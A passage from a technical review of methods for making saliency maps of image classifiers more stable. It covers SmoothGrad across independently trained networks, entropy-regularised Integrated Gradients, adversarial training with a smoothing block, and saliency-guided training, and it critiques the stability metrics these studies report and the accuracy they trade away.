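| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
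| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing raised the number of top-500 pixels shared by the two ResNet50s trained on separate halves from roughly 57 to 109, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Almost four fifths of the top pixels still differed between the models. SSIM and the overlap of top pixels were highest at an intermediate noise level σ.

Each row of the table compares only two networks, and those trained on separate halves of the data differ in both their data and the randomness of training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the seed. Ye and Farnia also trained ten networks on ten separate parts of ImageNet. As in the experiment with two halves, smoothing reduced the variance between the networks' maps but moved the maps further from the plain gradients.

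The comparison does not include an untrained network, so it can't show whether smoothing brings out what the networks have learned in common or only the shape of the photograph, which any network would respond to. Ye and Farnia leave the effect of σ on randomisation tests to future work.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also leave the trained network alone. Like Integrated Gradients, their method follows a path from a baseline to the input. At step k the network's output changes by $\delta f_k$, and the method divides that change among the features according to their gradients $g_i$:

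$$\phi_i=\sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f_k,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ determines how evenly the features share the change. At the recommended τ = 3, features with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 get weights that differ by only 8%. Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small input change into the part from the change in the output and the part from the shift in the weights. Their bound on the second part is proportional to 1/τ, while their bound on the first does not depend on τ. With a very large τ, every feature would get the same score, so the scores would be steady but useless for ranking features.

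Much of the large reported gain in stability comes from how stability was measured. On ResNet101, the new method's max-sensitivity was 0.000086, compared with 0.687 for Integrated Gradients. The new method spreads its scores almost evenly over about 150,000 inputs, so the scores and any changes in them are tiny. A measure that divides by the size of the map shows a smaller improvement, from 30.3 to 1.07. Even that measure is a poor guide to rankings, because nearly tied features can swap places with hardly any change in their scores.

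Myana and colleagues test stability on public pretrained networks and change only the inputs, so their results provide no evidence about retraining. The formula also gives no reason to expect much help with interchangeable features. A larger squared gradient always gets a larger weight, so the two linear models with opposite weights would still rank their features in opposite orders.

### Training for lower curvature

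Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the training instead. They start from a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. Its input gradient is H′(w·x)w. If the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The second derivative H″ measures curvature, so flatter activations and smaller weights give steadier gradients. Halving all the weights divides the bound by four.

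This is a reasonable motivation, but in this model the gradient always points along w, so the feature ranking is the same at every input regardless of the curvature. The seed affects the ranking by changing the direction of w, which the bound does not restrict.

To make real networks smoother, Bhusal and colleagues use adversarial training. For every batch, a search finds a small change δ to each image that raises the loss as much as possible, and the network then trains on the altered images:

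$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and no pixel may change by more than ε. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search takes 40 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Training one such network can therefore take as much computation as training 30 or 40 ordinary ones, which would be enough for a good average over seeds.

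They also add a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map A, the grid of outputs from one filter, over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

$$A+\text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

The table gives the results for plain gradients. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal saliency and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. Relative output stability is the largest relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, so lower is better.

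| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
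| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, it also made the clean and noisy maps more similar by SSIM, and the smoothing block increased that similarity further. But relative output stability got worse, and smoothing recovered only part of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off, but the measure may exaggerate it. It divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and a higher score means less stability. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, which raises the score even if the maps are just as steady.

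The benefit of the smoothing block for this measure is also hard to distinguish from chance. With the stated settings, the Gaussian filter is so wide for its 3 × 3 window that its nine weights are almost equal, which makes it nearly the same as a plain averaging filter. Yet with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the score was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter, 10.18 with the averaging filter and 9.19 with neither. The two filters' scores differed more from each other than either did from the score with no filter. Variation between training runs is the likely reason, but Bhusal and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how large it is.

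In a survey of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% found the maps from the smoothed adversarial network the most comprehensible, and 15% preferred those from the ordinary network. This can help in choosing maps for display, but the survey measured how the maps look, and Guided Backpropagation produces attractive maps even from random weights.

All the stability tests in the study change the inputs of a trained network, not the seed. Two identical features show why the results may not carry over. An adversary that can change each feature by up to ε can change a linear output by

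$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$$

This equals ε for weights of (0.70, 0.30), (0.30, 0.70) or (1, 0), so this kind of adversarial training does not favour any of them, and the ranking still depends on the seed. Training against an adversary limited by the total length of the change would favour equal weights and bring the two scores closer together, much as weight decay does. Deep networks could behave differently, and training ten networks with each method and comparing their top-k overlap could test this.

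### Saliency-guided training

An earlier method puts the gradient itself into the training. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeat three steps for every batch:

1. Compute the input gradient for each example X.
2. Make a copy X̃ in which random values replace the k features with the lowest gradients. In text, the preceding high-ranked word replaces a low-ranked one.
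3. Update the weights to classify X correctly and to give similar probabilities for X and X̃.

The loss is

$$L\big(f(X),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

where the added term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The network learns to ignore the masked features, so their gradients shrink. As written, the method sorts signed gradients, which would mask strongly negative features first, although the description suggests that the smallest absolute values are meant.

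On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took about 118 epochs of 24 seconds each, or 47 minutes in total. Saliency-guided training took 124 epochs of 75 seconds each, or 155 minutes, which is still far less time than 30 ordinary training runs would take. The method also needs twice the memory.

The measured benefits varied across datasets and models. Ismail and colleagues removed the words with the highest gradients from film reviews and measured how far the predicted probability fell. That drop grew from 0.200 to 0.240, but on a fact-checking dataset it grew only from 0.007 to 0.008. On simulated time series, plain gradients identified the informative features more precisely in a convolutional network but slightly less precisely in a transformer.

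The results are averages over five training runs, but the main results do not compare saliency between runs. Saliency-guided training could widen the differences between seeds when features are interchangeable. In the earlier example of linear models with weights (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70), training would mask each model's lower-ranked feature and push the weights towards (1, 0) and (0, 1), which fit the data equally well. Each map would look cleaner, but the cosine similarity between the two would fall from 0.72 to 0.

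### Explaining a different network

Training for steady gradients produces a different network, so its explanations do not apply to the original. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network correctly classified at least 10% of the test images that the smoothed adversarial network got wrong. On Imagenette, that share was at least 29%. A saliency map from the new network can't explain the original network's decisions on those images, because the two networks classify them differently. Even when both networks assign the same label, they may do so for different reasons.

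Deploying the new network answers the objection, because its saliency then describes the network that makes the decisions. Whether this is a good idea depends on how much accuracy the owner gives up. The smoothed CIFAR-10 network loses 10 points of accuracy but gains 49 points under attack, which could be justified for a system with real adversaries. On Imagenette, the smoothed network loses 30 points and gains 12, which few people would accept for a tidier map. Deployment is easier to justify with saliency-guided training, since Ismail and colleagues report that it preserves accuracy.

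Changing the network matters less to a scientist who is studying the data, because they aren't trying to explain the original network's decision. But a less accurate network may have missed real patterns, and it was still trained from only one seed.

SmoothGrad faces a milder form of the objection, because it explains the blurred function and not the network. The network's owner could deploy the blurred function by averaging the logits over noisy copies of each input. SmoothGrad would then give the logit gradient of the deployed classifier, apart from sampling error. However, each prediction might need 100 forward passes, and the network would have to stay accurate on noisy inputs. Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients avoids the objection because it uses the deployed network's own gradients.

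Ye and Farnia suggest favouring fidelity when debugging a mistake and stability when looking for patterns in the data. That seems right for SmoothGrad, where σ can be set separately for each use without changing the network. With a training method, the network's owner has to choose before seeing any explanation, and the choice affects every prediction.
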